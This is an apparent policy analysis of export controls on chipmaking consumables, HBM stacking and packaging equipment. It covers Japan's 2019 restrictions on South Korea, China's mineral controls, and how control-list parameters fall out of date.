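Each wavelength needs its own resist chemistry, and buyers judge a resist by how fine and smooth its lines are and how little light it needs. The main suppliers of advanced grades are the Japanese companies Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Fujifilm. JSR strengthened its position in 2021 by buying Inpria, an American maker of EUV resist. Jang, in *Japan Accelerates Semiconductor Process Market Share... Domestic Technology Still 'Scarce'*, puts Inpria's share of the EUV resist market at over 90%. That figure is more plausible as a share of metal-oxide resists, Inpria's speciality, since Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and others also sell EUV resist.

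US entry 3C002 covers resists for wavelengths "less than 193 nm", according to Base's *ECCN 3C002*, a reproduction of the entry. Resist for immersion scanners falls just outside that limit because the scanners use 193 nm light. The EU and Japan have the same limit, which comes from the Wassenaar list. The United States has since done little to extend its controls on materials. The December amendments in BIS (2024) changed entries for machines, memory, software and technology, but none for materials.

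### Gases and acids

Tungsten hexafluoride carries tungsten into a deposition chamber. There it reacts with hydrogen, leaving tungsten metal on the wafer and hydrogen fluoride as waste:

WF<sub>6</sub> + 3H<sub>2</sub> → W + 6HF

Fabs use tungsten hexafluoride gas to deposit tungsten in the contacts of logic chips and the wiring of NAND memory, in both old and new chips. The main suppliers include SK Specialty of South Korea, Kanto Denka of Japan and PERIC of China. Denying the gas to China would achieve little, because China makes it and mines most of the world's tungsten. Disilane, which deposits silicon films at lower temperatures than the more common silane, also has several suppliers, including Mitsui Chemicals and Air Liquide of France.

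The Wassenaar list, like the US one, has no entry for ordinary chipmaking grades of either gas. In Base's listing, the nearest US entry, 3C004, covers hydrides of phosphorus, arsenic or antimony with a purity above 99.999%. Applying that threshold to tungsten hexafluoride would not separate advanced fabs from older ones, because older fabs also buy gas of that purity.

Hydrogen fluoride cleans wafers and etches silicon oxide, either as a gas or dissolved in water as hydrofluoric acid. Two Japanese companies, Stella Chemifa and Morita Chemical, share the world market for the high-purity grade, according to Asia Economy's *Japan Grants Additional Permission for Hydrogen Fluoride Exports... What's Behind It?*. Suppliers advertise purities up to "twelve nines", or one part impurity per trillion. The United States, Japan and the EU all control hydrogen fluoride, but they do so because it can be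 used to make the nerve agent sarin.

### Quartz, silicon carbide and wafers

Quartz tubes, windows and rings withstand heat and plasma without shedding metal atoms onto the wafer. Heraeus of Germany and Tosoh and Shin-Etsu Quartz of Japan are leading makers. Silicon carbide is harder than quartz and wears away more slowly, so some etching machines use it for the ring around the wafer. Tokai Carbon of Japan is one supplier. The US list covers such parts only if they are specially designed for a listed machine.

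Wafer makers also melt silicon in quartz crucibles, and the best sand for them comes from Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Hurricane Helene stopped both mining companies there in September 2024, but they resumed production within weeks and chipmakers reported no serious shortage. The industry evidently had enough stock to cover a short interruption.

Five companies make most 300-millimetre wafers: Shin-Etsu and Sumco in Japan, GlobalWafers in Taiwan, Siltronic in Germany and SK Siltron in South Korea. Chinese companies make them too. The silicon starts out about 99.999999999% pure, and customers also specify flatness and crystal defects. The US, EU and Japanese lists cover only special kinds of wafer, such as those with stacked crystalline layers of certain materials, and leave out plain silicon wafers.

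Al Ramiah and colleagues leave wafers out of their register, which is probably a mistake. A fab can't finish more wafers than it starts with, so deliveries of blank wafers put an upper limit on its output, though they don't show what the fab printed on them.

### Japan's 2019 controls on South Korea

The best test of a restriction on chip materials began on 1 July 2019, when Japan announced stricter licensing for exports to South Korea of photoresist, fluorinated polyimide and hydrogen fluoride. From 4 July, Japanese exporters needed a separate licence for each contract instead of a bulk licence. The rule also covered related technology, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. In August, Japan removed South Korea from its list of preferred trading partners.

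The Japanese government cited "inappropriate incidents" in South Korea's handling of sensitive goods. The Korean government called the measure retaliation for a 2018 court ruling that ordered Japanese companies to compensate wartime forced labourers. Japan may have had both motives, and its complaint had some basis. CISTEC's *On the Revision of Japan’s Application of Export Controls* (2019), a defence of the rule by a Japanese export-control body, cites Korean records of 39,650 kilograms of hydrogen fluoride being returned to Japan as defective, while Japanese customs recorded only 120 kilograms. CISTEC also reports that Korean companies sent about 4,000 of the 36,800 tonnes they bought from Japan in 2018 on to their factories in China. Officials keeping a register of chip materials would constantly have to resolve discrepancies like these.

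The rule was much narrower than its three headings suggest. It covered only EUV photoresist and polyimide for a few new uses, which CISTEC puts at less than 1% of the trade, but it covered hydrogen fluoride far more broadly because of that chemical's link to chemical weapons. The case therefore provides almost no evidence about the effects of denying a country the 193-nanometre resist that most advanced layers need.

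#### What happened to trade

Kim (2024), in *Responding to Semiconductor Supply Chain Disruptions*, compared Korean imports in the 18 months before the announcement with those in the 18 months after. In the table, 100 is the average monthly value of imports from Japan before July 2019.

| Measure | Photoresist | Fluorinated polyimide | Hydrogen fluoride |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's share of imports before | 93.6% | 44.6% | 42.8% |
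| Imports from Japan, July 2019 | 192 | 109 | 17 |
| Monthly average, July to December 2019 | 99 | 85 | 8 |
| Monthly average, July 2019 to December 2020 | 110 | 83 | 12 |
| Japan's share of imports after | 93.8% | 39.9% | 10.9% |

The photoresist shares exclude Belgium, for reasons explained below. Japanese figures also show the fall in hydrogen fluoride, with exports to South Korea of 479 tonnes in July, down 83.7% from June (The Japan Times, 2019).

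Korean chipmakers stockpiled photoresist and switched suppliers for hydrogen fluoride. Resist imports from Japan almost doubled in July, fell well below normal from September, and returned to their old level after a year. Ordinary resist needed no licence under the new rule, so buyers evidently feared that Japan would extend it. Kim's model, in which a chipmaker can either stockpile or find another supplier, reproduced both responses. Japan's initial share of imports was an important predictor of the response, because chipmakers could hardly buy resist anywhere else, while hydrogen fluoride already had other sources.

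Kim's figures also imply that South Korea's total imports of hydrogen fluoride fell by about half. Makioka and Zhang (2024), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, found little change in the total. They used a broader customs category, so the two results could both be right if Korean companies were buying ordinary acid abroad and purifying it at home. Makioka and Zhang compared the restricted goods with similar chemicals and other destinations, and estimated that the controls cut the value of Japan's hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea by 96.8% in the third quarter of 2019. They found no clear effect on Japanese exports of the other two materials.

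South Korean buyers also obtained EUV resist through Belgium. The value of Korean resist imports from there rose roughly tenfold in the same quarter, mostly because the price per kilogram went up. The higher price suggests the imports were EUV resist, which costs about $3,500–4,400 per kilogram, while the resist South Korea bought from Japan in 2018 averaged $150. According to Kim, Samsung obtained six to ten months' supply from a Belgian company owned by JSR. Makioka and Zhang call this a successful substitution, but Kim objects that the Belgian resist did not truly replace the Japanese product. Buying from Belgium did let buyers avoid Japanese export licensing, but it would not have if Japan's rule had covered products made abroad with Japanese technology, as the US foreign direct product rule does for US technology.

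#### Effects on chip output

There is no good evidence that Japan's controls reduced chip production. In October 2019 South Korea's industry ministry said it had no reports of actual damage to production. CISTEC, which quotes this statement, is defending Japan, but the ministry would have gained by reporting damage because it had a complaint against Japan before the World Trade Organization.

Makioka and Zhang found a drop in the quantity of Korean chip exports at the end of 2019, but they call the result inconclusive because demand for memory chips was already weak. They also found that imports of chipmaking machines from the Netherlands fell by 98.6% in the third quarter, and suggest that Korean firms paused purchases for lack of chemicals. The chemical shortage seems unlikely to be the main reason, because fabs order such machines many months ahead and memory makers had other reasons to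 postpone investment during a slump.

Japan mostly delayed shipments and rarely, if ever, blocked them for good. METI, Japan's trade ministry, announced the first licence on 8 August. By November, CISTEC reported reviews of 30–40 days for EUV resist and 50–90 days for hydrogen fluoride gas. Japan approved no exports of liquid hydrogen fluoride until November, so Kim's claim that Japan applied no restrictions in practice is too generous in that case. The delay also hurt the seller, Stella Chemifa, whose operating profit fell by 88% in the third quarter of 2019, according to Asia Economy.

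#### How far South Korea replaced each material

Korean companies cut their reliance on Japanese hydrogen fluoride after 2019, contrary to a Citigroup analyst's claim to the Taipei Times that year that Japanese suppliers' accumulated experience was "just too big for new players". Soulbrain finished a plant for the high-purity liquid in early 2020, and SK Materials began mass production of the gas a few months later. Asia Economy's *Resolving Supply Uncertainty of Photoresists with 70% Dependency Rate* reports that Japan's share of Korean hydrogen fluoride imports fell from 32.2% in 2019 to 7.7% in 2022. Korean companies bought 91% less chip-grade hydrogen fluoride from Japan in 2022 than in 2018.

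The analyst was closer to the truth about photoresist. Japan's share fell only from 88.3% to 77.4% over the same three years, and Dongjin Semichem, a Korean supplier, did not mass-produce a replacement until the end of 2022. Later figures conflict. SemiMedia (2025) puts dependence on Japan at 65.4% in 2024, while DIGITIMES puts Japan's share of supply at about 95% in the same year. DIGITIMES also cites customs data showing that imports from Japan fell from 992.6 tonnes in 2020 to 668.7 in 2023. Domestic resist may have replaced some of that tonnage while Japan still supplied most of what South Korea imported. By either figure, South Korea still depended heavily on Japan five years after the controls began.

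For fluorinated polyimide, Japan's share fell from 42.9% to 33.3%. This is weak evidence about chips, because the material is used mainly in flexible displays. In March 2023 Japan agreed to lift all three controls, and it formally lifted them that June.

The South Korean case is good evidence that chipmakers can survive a few months of delay, and that an announcement alone is enough to make them stockpile. We can learn little from it about a long ban, because the serious interruption ended within months and South Korea could buy from Belgium, Taiwan and the United States throughout, although the rule formally lasted almost four years. A Chinese fab facing a joint ban by Japan and its allies would not have those alternatives, and its stock of resist would expire within about a year. But China would have a stronger reason to develop replacements than South Korea did, because Korean companies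 could expect Japanese resist to keep arriving.

### China's mineral controls

China uses the same method against the United States, but further up the supply chain. It refines nearly all of the world's gallium and most of the germanium and rare earths. Gallium is used in radio, power and optical chips, and germanium is used in the silicon-germanium layers of some advanced transistors. Yttrium, a rare earth, protects the walls of etching chambers, and other rare earths are used in the magnets in motors and pumps.

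In 2023 China began to require licences for gallium and germanium exports. In December 2024, the day after BIS published its new equipment controls, China banned sales of both metals and antimony to the United States. *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024) describes the ban as retaliation. China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and their magnets in April 2025, and announced a much wider set of controls that October. *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* (Triolo) calls the emerging system a mirror image of the US one, with its own end-use rules and controls that apply in other countries. Under the October rules, officials would review rare earth exports case by case if they were for logic chips of 14 nanometres or less, or for memory with at least 256 layers.

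Much of this was on hold in late November 2026:

| Chinese measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium exports to any country (2023) | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, with stricter checks on graphite (December 2024) | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on goods with both civilian and military uses for US military users (December 2024) | In force |
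| Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets (April 2025) | In force |
| Wider rare earth controls (October 2025) | Suspended until January 2027 |

The dates for the metals come from Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that the military ban remains. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) covers the rare earth extension, which preserves part of a deal between Presidents Xi and Trump.

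These minerals are even less specific to frontier chips than photoresist is, which gives China more leverage because a ban also affects carmakers and arms manufacturers. Triolo, a critic of the US controls, expects the threat to constrain American policy towards China for a decade. That is a guess, but the United States did suspend its rule on half-owned affiliates as part of the same truce. Unlike resist, metals don't expire, so a government with enough warning could store several years' supply. The two-month extensions give American buyers a chance to stockpile, as long as China grants the licences.

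### Which consumables are specific to frontier chips

Only the EUV consumables come close to passing this test. Makers of older chips don't need EUV blanks, masks, pellicles or resist, but makers of phone processors do. Hydrogen fluoride, tungsten hexafluoride, disilane, quartz parts and plain wafers all fail because fabs of nearly every generation need them. Resist for immersion scanners also fails because the same product can be used to print car chips. If a government wanted to list a deposition chemical, ruthenium or molybdenum compounds would be better candidates than tungsten hexafluoride, because those metals are mainly found in newer chips.

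Losing immersion resist would hurt China more today than losing the materials that pass the test for denial. Controls on EUV materials, which do pass, will matter mainly if China gets its own EUV scanner working. To spare ordinary chipmakers, Japan would have to withhold immersion resist only from advanced fabs, and those fabs could try to buy it from a neighbour that is still allowed to receive it.

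Choosing which materials to include is easier for a register. Hoya and AGC could report every EUV mask blank they ship, and an order from a country with no declared EUV scanner would be a good reason for an inspection.

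## Equipment for stacking memory and packaging chips

A fab with enough scanners, spare parts and photoresist can print processors, but an AI accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and dense wiring between the memory and the processor. Packaging once mostly meant protecting a finished chip and connecting it to a circuit board, and regulators gave it little attention. That changed with the AI boom, and in 2023 TSMC's chairman blamed the shortage of AI chips on the company's packaging capacity.

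HBM owes its speed to the number of its connections. A stack of HBM3E, the generation that now earns most HBM revenue, has 1,024 data lines that each carry at least 9.2 gigabits per second, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026), an article on a Hungarian hardware site:

1,024 × 9.2 ÷ 8 ≈ 1,180 gigabytes per second

An ordinary PC memory module has 64 data lines and less than 5% of the bandwidth of one stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). An accelerator with eight HBM stacks needs more than 8,000 data lines, far too many for a circuit board, so they have to run inside the package.

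Without this bandwidth, an expensive processor spends much of its time waiting for data. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* cites an estimate that HBM accounts for about half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. Yet the US controls of 2022 and 2023 left Chinese companies largely free to import HBM, and Huawei bought most of its supply from Samsung.

Both technologies also have few suppliers. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate HBM. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) found no alternative of comparable scale or yield to CoWoS, TSMC's method of joining memory to processors.

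### Building an HBM stack

An HBM stack consists of a base die, which handles communication with the processor, and usually 8 or 12 memory dies on top. The maker starts with finished memory wafers and goes through these steps:

1. **Etching the vias.** A deep-etching machine cuts holes about 5 micrometres wide and 50 deep into the silicon. It alternates between cutting and coating the walls so that the hole stays narrow. Lam Research and Applied Materials are leading suppliers, and AMEC and Naura make such machines in China.
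2. **Filling them.** Deposition machines line each hole with an insulator and a metal barrier, and an electroplating machine fills it with copper. Applied Materials, Lam Research and ACM Research sell plating machines. A polisher from Applied Materials or Ebara removes the excess copper.
3. **Thinning the wafer.** The maker glues the wafer to a carrier, using equipment from EV Group of Austria or SUSS MicroTec of Germany. A grinder, usually from the Japanese companies Disco or Tokyo Seimitsu, then reduces it from 775 micrometres to about 50.
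4. **Revealing the vias.** Another etching machine removes the last few micrometres of silicon and exposes the copper tips. Lam Research and KLA's subsidiary SPTS supply this equipment.
5. **Testing and cutting.** A prober from Tokyo Electron or Tokyo Seimitsu touches needles to the dies, and a tester from Advantest of Japan or Teradyne of the United States checks them. A saw, often from Disco, separates the dies.
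6. **Bonding.** A bonder stacks the good dies and joins their contacts. Hanmi of South Korea, ASMPT of Singapore and Samsung's subsidiary SEMES are important suppliers.
7. **Sealing and final testing.** The maker fills the gaps between the dies, encases the stack in resin and tests it again. Towa of Japan is a leading supplier of moulding machines.

Testing dies before bonding matters because one bad die can ruin the stack. If 95% of dies work and the maker stacks eight without testing them, only 66% of the stacks will contain eight good dies. Even when every die is good, about 8% of stacks will fail in bonding if each of eight bonds succeeds 99% of the time.

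### Joining the stack to a processor

CoWoS stands for "chip on wafer on substrate", which is also the order of assembly. In the original version, TSMC makes the interposer from a silicon wafer, with vias through it and wires less than a micrometre wide on top. These wires are much coarser than those in an advanced processor, so older lithography machines can print them.

A bonder then places the processor and the HBM stacks side by side on the interposer. Suppliers of these bonders include ASMPT and the Dutch company Besi. TSMC fills the gaps under the dies, moulds resin around them, thins the wafer from below to expose its vias, and adds solder bumps. A saw cuts the wafer into separate assemblies, and another machine mounts each one on a substrate that connects to the circuit board. CoWoS-L, a newer version, uses small silicon bridges within a larger layer instead of a single large piece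 of silicon.

A mistake at this stage is expensive because it can destroy a working processor and all its memory. A country that has just learned to package accelerators may therefore waste much of the HBM it has managed to obtain.

### Thermocompression and hybrid bonding

In thermocompression bonding, a heated tool presses one die onto another and melts tiny solder bumps between their copper contacts. SK Hynix uses a variant that melts the solder throughout the stack at once. Hybrid bonding uses no solder. The machine brings two extremely flat surfaces together, their insulating areas stick, and heat makes the copper pads expand and fuse. A single particle between the surfaces can spoil many connections, so hybrid bonding needs much cleaner conditions than thermocompression bonding.

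The number of connections that fit in an area depends on the pitch of the contacts. On a square grid, the number per square millimetre is (1,000 ÷ pitch in micrometres)².

| | Thermocompression | Hybrid bonding |
|---|---|---|
| Typical pitch | About 20–55 micrometres | Below 10 micrometres, and near 1 for some whole-wafer bonding |
| Connections per square millimetre | 625 at a pitch of 40 | About 12,300 at a pitch of 9 |
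| Use in HBM | Volume production, including HBM3E | Development for later generations |
| Other uses | Server and phone processors | Phone image sensors, NAND memory, some AMD processors |
| Suppliers | Hanmi, ASMPT, SEMES | Besi for single dies; EV Group and Tokyo Electron for whole wafers |

Hybrid bonding also closes the gap between dies, so more layers fit into the same height and heat escapes more easily. These benefits grow with the number of layers, but memory makers have kept postponing the switch from bumps because bumps still work. A summary of SemiAnalysis's *Scaling the Memory Wall* (2025) calls hybrid bonding "a 2027+ problem".

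A ban on hybrid bonders would therefore do little to hinder the HBM China is trying to make now. It might also come too late to stop China learning the technique, since YMTC has used whole-wafer hybrid bonding in its NAND memory for years. Stacking single dies this way is harder than bonding whole wafers, because each die has to be kept clean and placed accurately.

### What the December 2024 rule added

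In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced controls on 24 types of equipment, three types of software, and HBM. Only a few of these concern stacking and packaging.

#### The limit on HBM

The new HBM entry, 3A090.c, uses a measure called memory bandwidth density:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area of the stack or package in square millimetres

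The entry covers high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, and the Bureau of Industry and Security noted that every stack then in production exceeded this. Dividing bandwidth by area keeps chip designers from avoiding the control by using a larger number of small stacks, each of which could stay below a limit on bandwidth alone.

A separate licence exception allows some sales of HBM with a bandwidth density below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. An early HBM2 stack with a bandwidth of 256 gigabytes per second and an area of about 92 square millimetres has a density of 2.8, so it may qualify. A typical HBM2E stack, at about 4, and an HBM3E stack, at about 10, do not. The 3.3 figure is the ceiling for this exception, although CSIS gives it as the threshold for the country-wide control. The difference has little practical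 effect. Rhodium Group describes the rule as an effective ban on HBM2E and anything better, and BIS presumes denial of licences for Chinese-owned buyers.

The exception works like a small register. The seller has to be American or from a close ally, sell directly to the company that designed the finished chip, and ship the HBM straight to the packaging site. If no American or allied company owns that site, it must return the finished packages to the seller, who counts the HBM inside them. If more than 1% of the HBM is unaccounted for, the seller has to stop the trade and explain the difference, or report it to BIS within 60 days. An AI-governance register could copy this method, because HBM is easy to count and the finished package has to contain it.

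HBM already packaged with a processor falls outside 3A090.c if processing is the package's main function. The entries for AI chips may cover the package, but only if it meets their performance thresholds. A package with a weak processor and good memory could fall outside both sets of controls, which would be a problem if a buyer found a way to remove the memory intact.

#### The tools on the list

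The table shows how the US list treated the main tools in the text that BIS published in December 2024.

| Tool | Nearest US entry | Main restriction on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| Via etching | 3B001.c.4, if the machine meets all its limits | Whole country |
| Via reveal | 3B001.c.3 | Whole country |
| Package-design software | 3D992.b, for complex packages with several dies | Whole country |
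| Copper plating for vias | None that names it | End-use and end-user rules |
| Processing the back of thinned wafers | 3B991.b.1.k, for wafers under 100 micrometres, except some polishing machines | End-use and end-user rules |
| Wafer probing | 3B992.b.3 | End-use and end-user rules |
| Memory testing | Expressly left out of 3B992.b.4 | End-use and end-user rules |
| Bonding | 3B991.b.3, for some bonders | End-use and end-user rules |

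3B991.b.3 covers die bonders for "hybrid integrated circuits" and machines that make several bonds in a single operation. It doesn't mention thermocompression or hybrid bonders. A thermocompression bonder arguably fits the second category because it joins thousands of bumps in one press, although the examples BIS gives are all older methods.

Whether a bonder needs a US licence also depends on the country it ships from. Suppose XMC, a YMTC subsidiary that is developing HBM and is one of the 16 designated companies, orders a bonder that falls under 3B991 and contains a chip made with US tools. Under the December 2024 text, ASMPT would need a US licence to ship it from Singapore. Hanmi, shipping from South Korea, and Besi, shipping from Malaysia, would not, because for shipments from those countries the rule covers only the more advanced machines in 3B993. If the buyer were CXMT, which is not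 a designated company, the rule would not apply to any of the three suppliers. By contrast, 3B001 would restrict the sale of a via-etching machine from South Korea to any Chinese buyer.

A supplier can still stop selling for its own reasons. TrendForce's *Hanmi Semiconductor Rumored to Halt TC Bonder Exports to China* (May 2025) relayed a Chinese report that Hanmi had told Chinese customers it would stop shipping thermocompression bonders. If the report was true, Hanmi's own decision restricted sales more than the US list did.

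### Finding a parameter for packaging tools

Grinders, probers and bonders also work on phone processors, image sensors, power chips and ordinary memory. BIS tried to avoid harming this trade by choosing parameters that describe HBM production, and it did so most carefully for via etching. Entry 3B001.c.4 covers machines that meet all of these limits:

- an aspect ratio, or depth divided by width, of at least 10:1
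- an etching speed above 7 micrometres per minute
- a variation in depth of no more than 2% across the wafer

BIS believes the aspect ratio separates advanced packaging from older uses, and this is plausible. An HBM via 5 micrometres wide and 50 deep has a ratio of 10:1, whereas many image sensors use much wider vias. But the ratio is easy to design around. Widening the HBM via to 6 micrometres would lower the ratio to 8.3:1. With 3,000 vias per die, the wider holes would take up only about 0.03 square millimetres more silicon, on a die of roughly 100 square millimetres. The maker would also have to leave more space around each via, but the total extra area would still be small.

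The speed limit has a similar weakness. A machine that etches 7 micrometres per minute takes about seven minutes to etch a 50-micrometre via. At 5 micrometres per minute it takes ten, so a factory could get the same output by buying 40% more of the slower machines. Together, the limits make HBM more expensive, but not impossible, to produce, especially as Chinese toolmakers sell their own etching machines.

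Bonding pitch is a worse test because a less sensitive product can have a finer pitch than a more sensitive one. The connections in a good phone's image sensor can be a few micrometres apart, while those in current HBM, the memory used for AI, are tens of micrometres apart. A limit of 10 micrometres would therefore cover the image sensor but not HBM. A limit of 60 would cover HBM along with many other products.

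Alignment accuracy also doesn't reliably separate HBM bonders from other machines. The 3B991 paragraph on die bonders starts at a placement accuracy of 10 micrometres, which many ordinary bonders now beat. HBM bonders need an accuracy of one or two micrometres, but so do machines that assemble lasers and optical parts for communications. Die thickness doesn't help much to distinguish HBM equipment either, since makers of ordinary NAND packages also stack very thin dies, connecting them with wires along the edge.

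For hybrid bonders, it works better to combine two criteria. A list could cover machines that place individual dies and bond them at a pitch below 10 micrometres. This would mostly not affect image sensors and NAND, because their makers bond whole wafers. It would affect some high-end processors, but few Chinese factories make ordinary products with such machines yet. Governments could adopt the control before HBM makers switch to hybrid bonding, when it would disrupt little trade.

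No comparable combination is available for thermocompression bonders. It would be better to require a licence for any bonder, grinder or tester that will be used to help make memory with a bandwidth density above 2 GB/s per square millimetre. BIS already uses that measure, and a memory maker cannot lower the density much without making the memory less useful for AI. The seller would have to know what the buyer will make, but that is less of a problem for this equipment than for etching machines, because only a few Chinese companies are trying to make HBM.

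The general definition of an advanced-node chip may already cover much of this. HardverFokusz.hu reports that CXMT's HBM3E has eight layers with 3,000 vias each, which is at the limit of "more than 3,000". But a 24-gigabyte stack holds 192 gigabits, so it would need an area of 960 square millimetres to stay within the density limit of 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre. Real stacks are about a ninth of that size, so they exceed the density limit. It is unclear whether the end-use rule's exclusion for packaging steps applies to stacking HBM. BIS could settle this by stating that stacking HBM counts as advanced-node production.

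### What limits China's AI-chip output

The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* first reported that CXMT was making HBM3E in small quantities. In Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), two people familiar with the plans put the yield at 20–30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. In tests, the memory performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. CXMT expected to begin limited production by the end of the year, and EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production as U.S. Rules Limit HBM Shipments* reported in early December that it had.

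Limited production still falls far short of what China's chip designers need. On 25 November, Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume yet. Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source.

HardverFokusz.hu puts CXMT's yield at about 30% for making the memory dies and 70% for the later steps, or 21% overall, which agrees with Reuters' figure. At that rate, CXMT would have to start about 38 dies for every working eight-layer stack. Perfect stacking would raise the overall yield only to 30%, while a 90% yield on the dies would raise it to 63%. If the split is right, CXMT's bigger problem is making the dies, so controls on the machines for that step matter more at present than controls on bonders. However, the split comes from a minor outlet, and a new production line can improve quickly.

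Earlier forecasts of Chinese output now look optimistic. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* estimated that China could make about 7 million HBM "dies" in 2026, enough for 600,000 accelerators comparable to Nvidia's H100. The estimate assumes eight stacks per accelerator and a 70% yield, so "dies" must mean whole stacks for the figures to agree. At CXMT's reported HBM3E yield, the same 7 million would supply 175,000 to 260,000 accelerators. SemiAnalysis had forecast 2 million stacks from CXMT in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators, according to The Decoder. Even that forecast looks high, because HBM3E production was only starting at the end of 2026.

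Huawei's target of 1.6 million logic dies for 2026 would be enough for 800,000 Ascend 910C accelerators, which use two logic dies and eight HBM stacks each. Those accelerators would need 6.4 million stacks, and CXMT's forecast output would cover less than a third of them. Huawei has made up some of the difference from stock. Rhodium Group reported that Chinese designers began stockpiling HBM in early 2024 and had a one-month grace period before the December controls took effect. The Decoder reports that Huawei's stock was enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910C accelerators, though SemiAnalysis expected it to run out by the end of 2025.

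The supply of logic dies is less likely to limit Ascend production. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC's advanced capacity would reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, and that Ascend production would need at most 20,000. At 80 dies per wafer and a yield of only 20%, that many wafers a month would give 3.8 million good dies a year, more than twice Huawei's target.

Prices also suggest that memory is in short supply. Chinese companies pay several times the normal price for HBM from unofficial channels, according to Reuters, and Huawei, Cambricon and two other designers have raised their AI-chip prices by 20–50% as memory costs rose. Cambricon's sales missed expectations as chip supply tightened (Popa, 2026, *CXMT to start AI memory production*).

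Much less evidence is available on packaging. JCET, SJ Semiconductor and other Chinese companies offer packages similar to CoWoS, but reliable figures on their output are scarce. Packaging capacity is unlikely to be the tightest limit while chip designers are short of memory. That could change if CXMT's memory yields improve faster than Chinese packaging companies can expand.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, also concludes that HBM is the main limit on how much AI computing power Huawei can produce. It estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled, smuggled and lower-bandwidth memory. With Chinese HBM alone, the figure could stay around 1% until 2028. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by 2030, after which the weaker performance of Huawei's processors would become the main limit.

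## Why lists fall out of date

BIS revised its October 2022 controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023 and again in 2024. Such controls fall out of date partly because their limits are public, so sellers and buyers can adjust to them. Chinese toolmakers are also working on replacements, and engineers elsewhere are finding new ways to make chips.

### Products just outside a limit

The best-documented case involves chips rather than machines. In October 2022 BIS restricted AI chips that exceeded a limit on computing performance and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which was almost the same chip but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. That was enough to avoid the control, and the data rate mattered less to Nvidia's customers than computing performance.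 CSIS (2025) quotes BIS's later judgement that such chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition on data exchange. Its main measure became total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia then designed the H20, which performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

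296 × 8 = 2,368

One of the new limits was 2,400. The H20 also had a lot of fast memory, which helps in running large models, but none of the limits measured memory. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 too.

Comparable cases are hard to find among toolmakers, which have instead changed where they build their machines and whose parts they use. US rules cover some foreign machines only if controlled American parts exceed a set share of the value, usually 10% or 25%, though for certain lithography machines any such part is enough. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich, 2024) reports an industry participant's claim that a Japanese toolmaker was removing American parts and advertising its machines as outside US jurisdiction. The participant suggested that this was widespread, but that is only one account.

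There is better evidence that toolmakers have moved production abroad. In CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, Gregory Allen compared the three big American toolmakers' equipment sales to China with US exports of such equipment to China. Sales were 1.1 times exports in 2016, 1.5 times in 2020 and 3.1 times in 2024. At the 2024 ratio, only about a third of the equipment shipped from the United States. Industry sources told Allen that much of the change began as a legal way around rules that applied only to exports from the United States. BIS's foreign direct product rules have since closed part of this route, but the toolmakers' factories in Singapore and Malaysia remain.

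### New methods that an entry does not describe

Chinese fabs reached 7 nanometres despite the Dutch ban on EUV sales by exposing the same layers several times with older scanners. Four newer technologies could make other list entries less effective. The table compares them with the current US wording.

| Technology | What changes | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Nanoimprint lithography | A machine presses a patterned mould into the resist | Good: 3B001.f.2 covers imprint machines that can make features of 45 nanometres or less, and f.5 is a stricter paragraph for the most accurate ones |
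| X-ray lithography | The wavelength falls to around a nanometre or less | Good for the scanner, doubtful for the X-ray source |
| New transistor structures | Transistors sit on top of each other, or use new materials | Good for the definition of an advanced fab, patchy for machines |
| Backside power | The wires that supply power move to the back of the wafer | Patchy |

Nanoimprint needed its own paragraph in the control list because the resolution formula does not work for it. The machine hardens the resist with ultraviolet light, but the mould, not the wavelength, sets the size of the features. Canon of Japan already sells such machines.

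Entry 3B001.f.1 names X-ray methods and covers any wavelength below 193 nanometres. Substrate, an American start-up, plans to produce its X-rays with a particle accelerator. An accelerator built specially for a listed scanner would count as a specially designed component, but one built for general research might not.

A fab that stacks one transistor on another still counts as advanced because its transistors are non-planar. The entries for machines go out of date more easily because they describe particular processes. For example, if chipmakers replaced the silicon-germanium between the silicon sheets of a gate-all-around transistor with another material, they would need different etching machines, and BIS would need a different paragraph to cover those machines.

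Backside power, which moves a chip's power wires from the front to the back, causes two problems for control lists. To reach the back of the transistors, a fab bonds the wafer to a second one and grinds away nearly all of the first wafer's silicon, and the US list controls bonding and grinding equipment only lightly. Moving the power wires also leaves more room on the front. On a test chip in 2023, Intel widened the pitch of its tightest wiring from 30 to 36 nanometres without losing performance. A better chip can therefore have coarser wiring, which undermines any control parameter that uses fine pitch to identify an advanced process.

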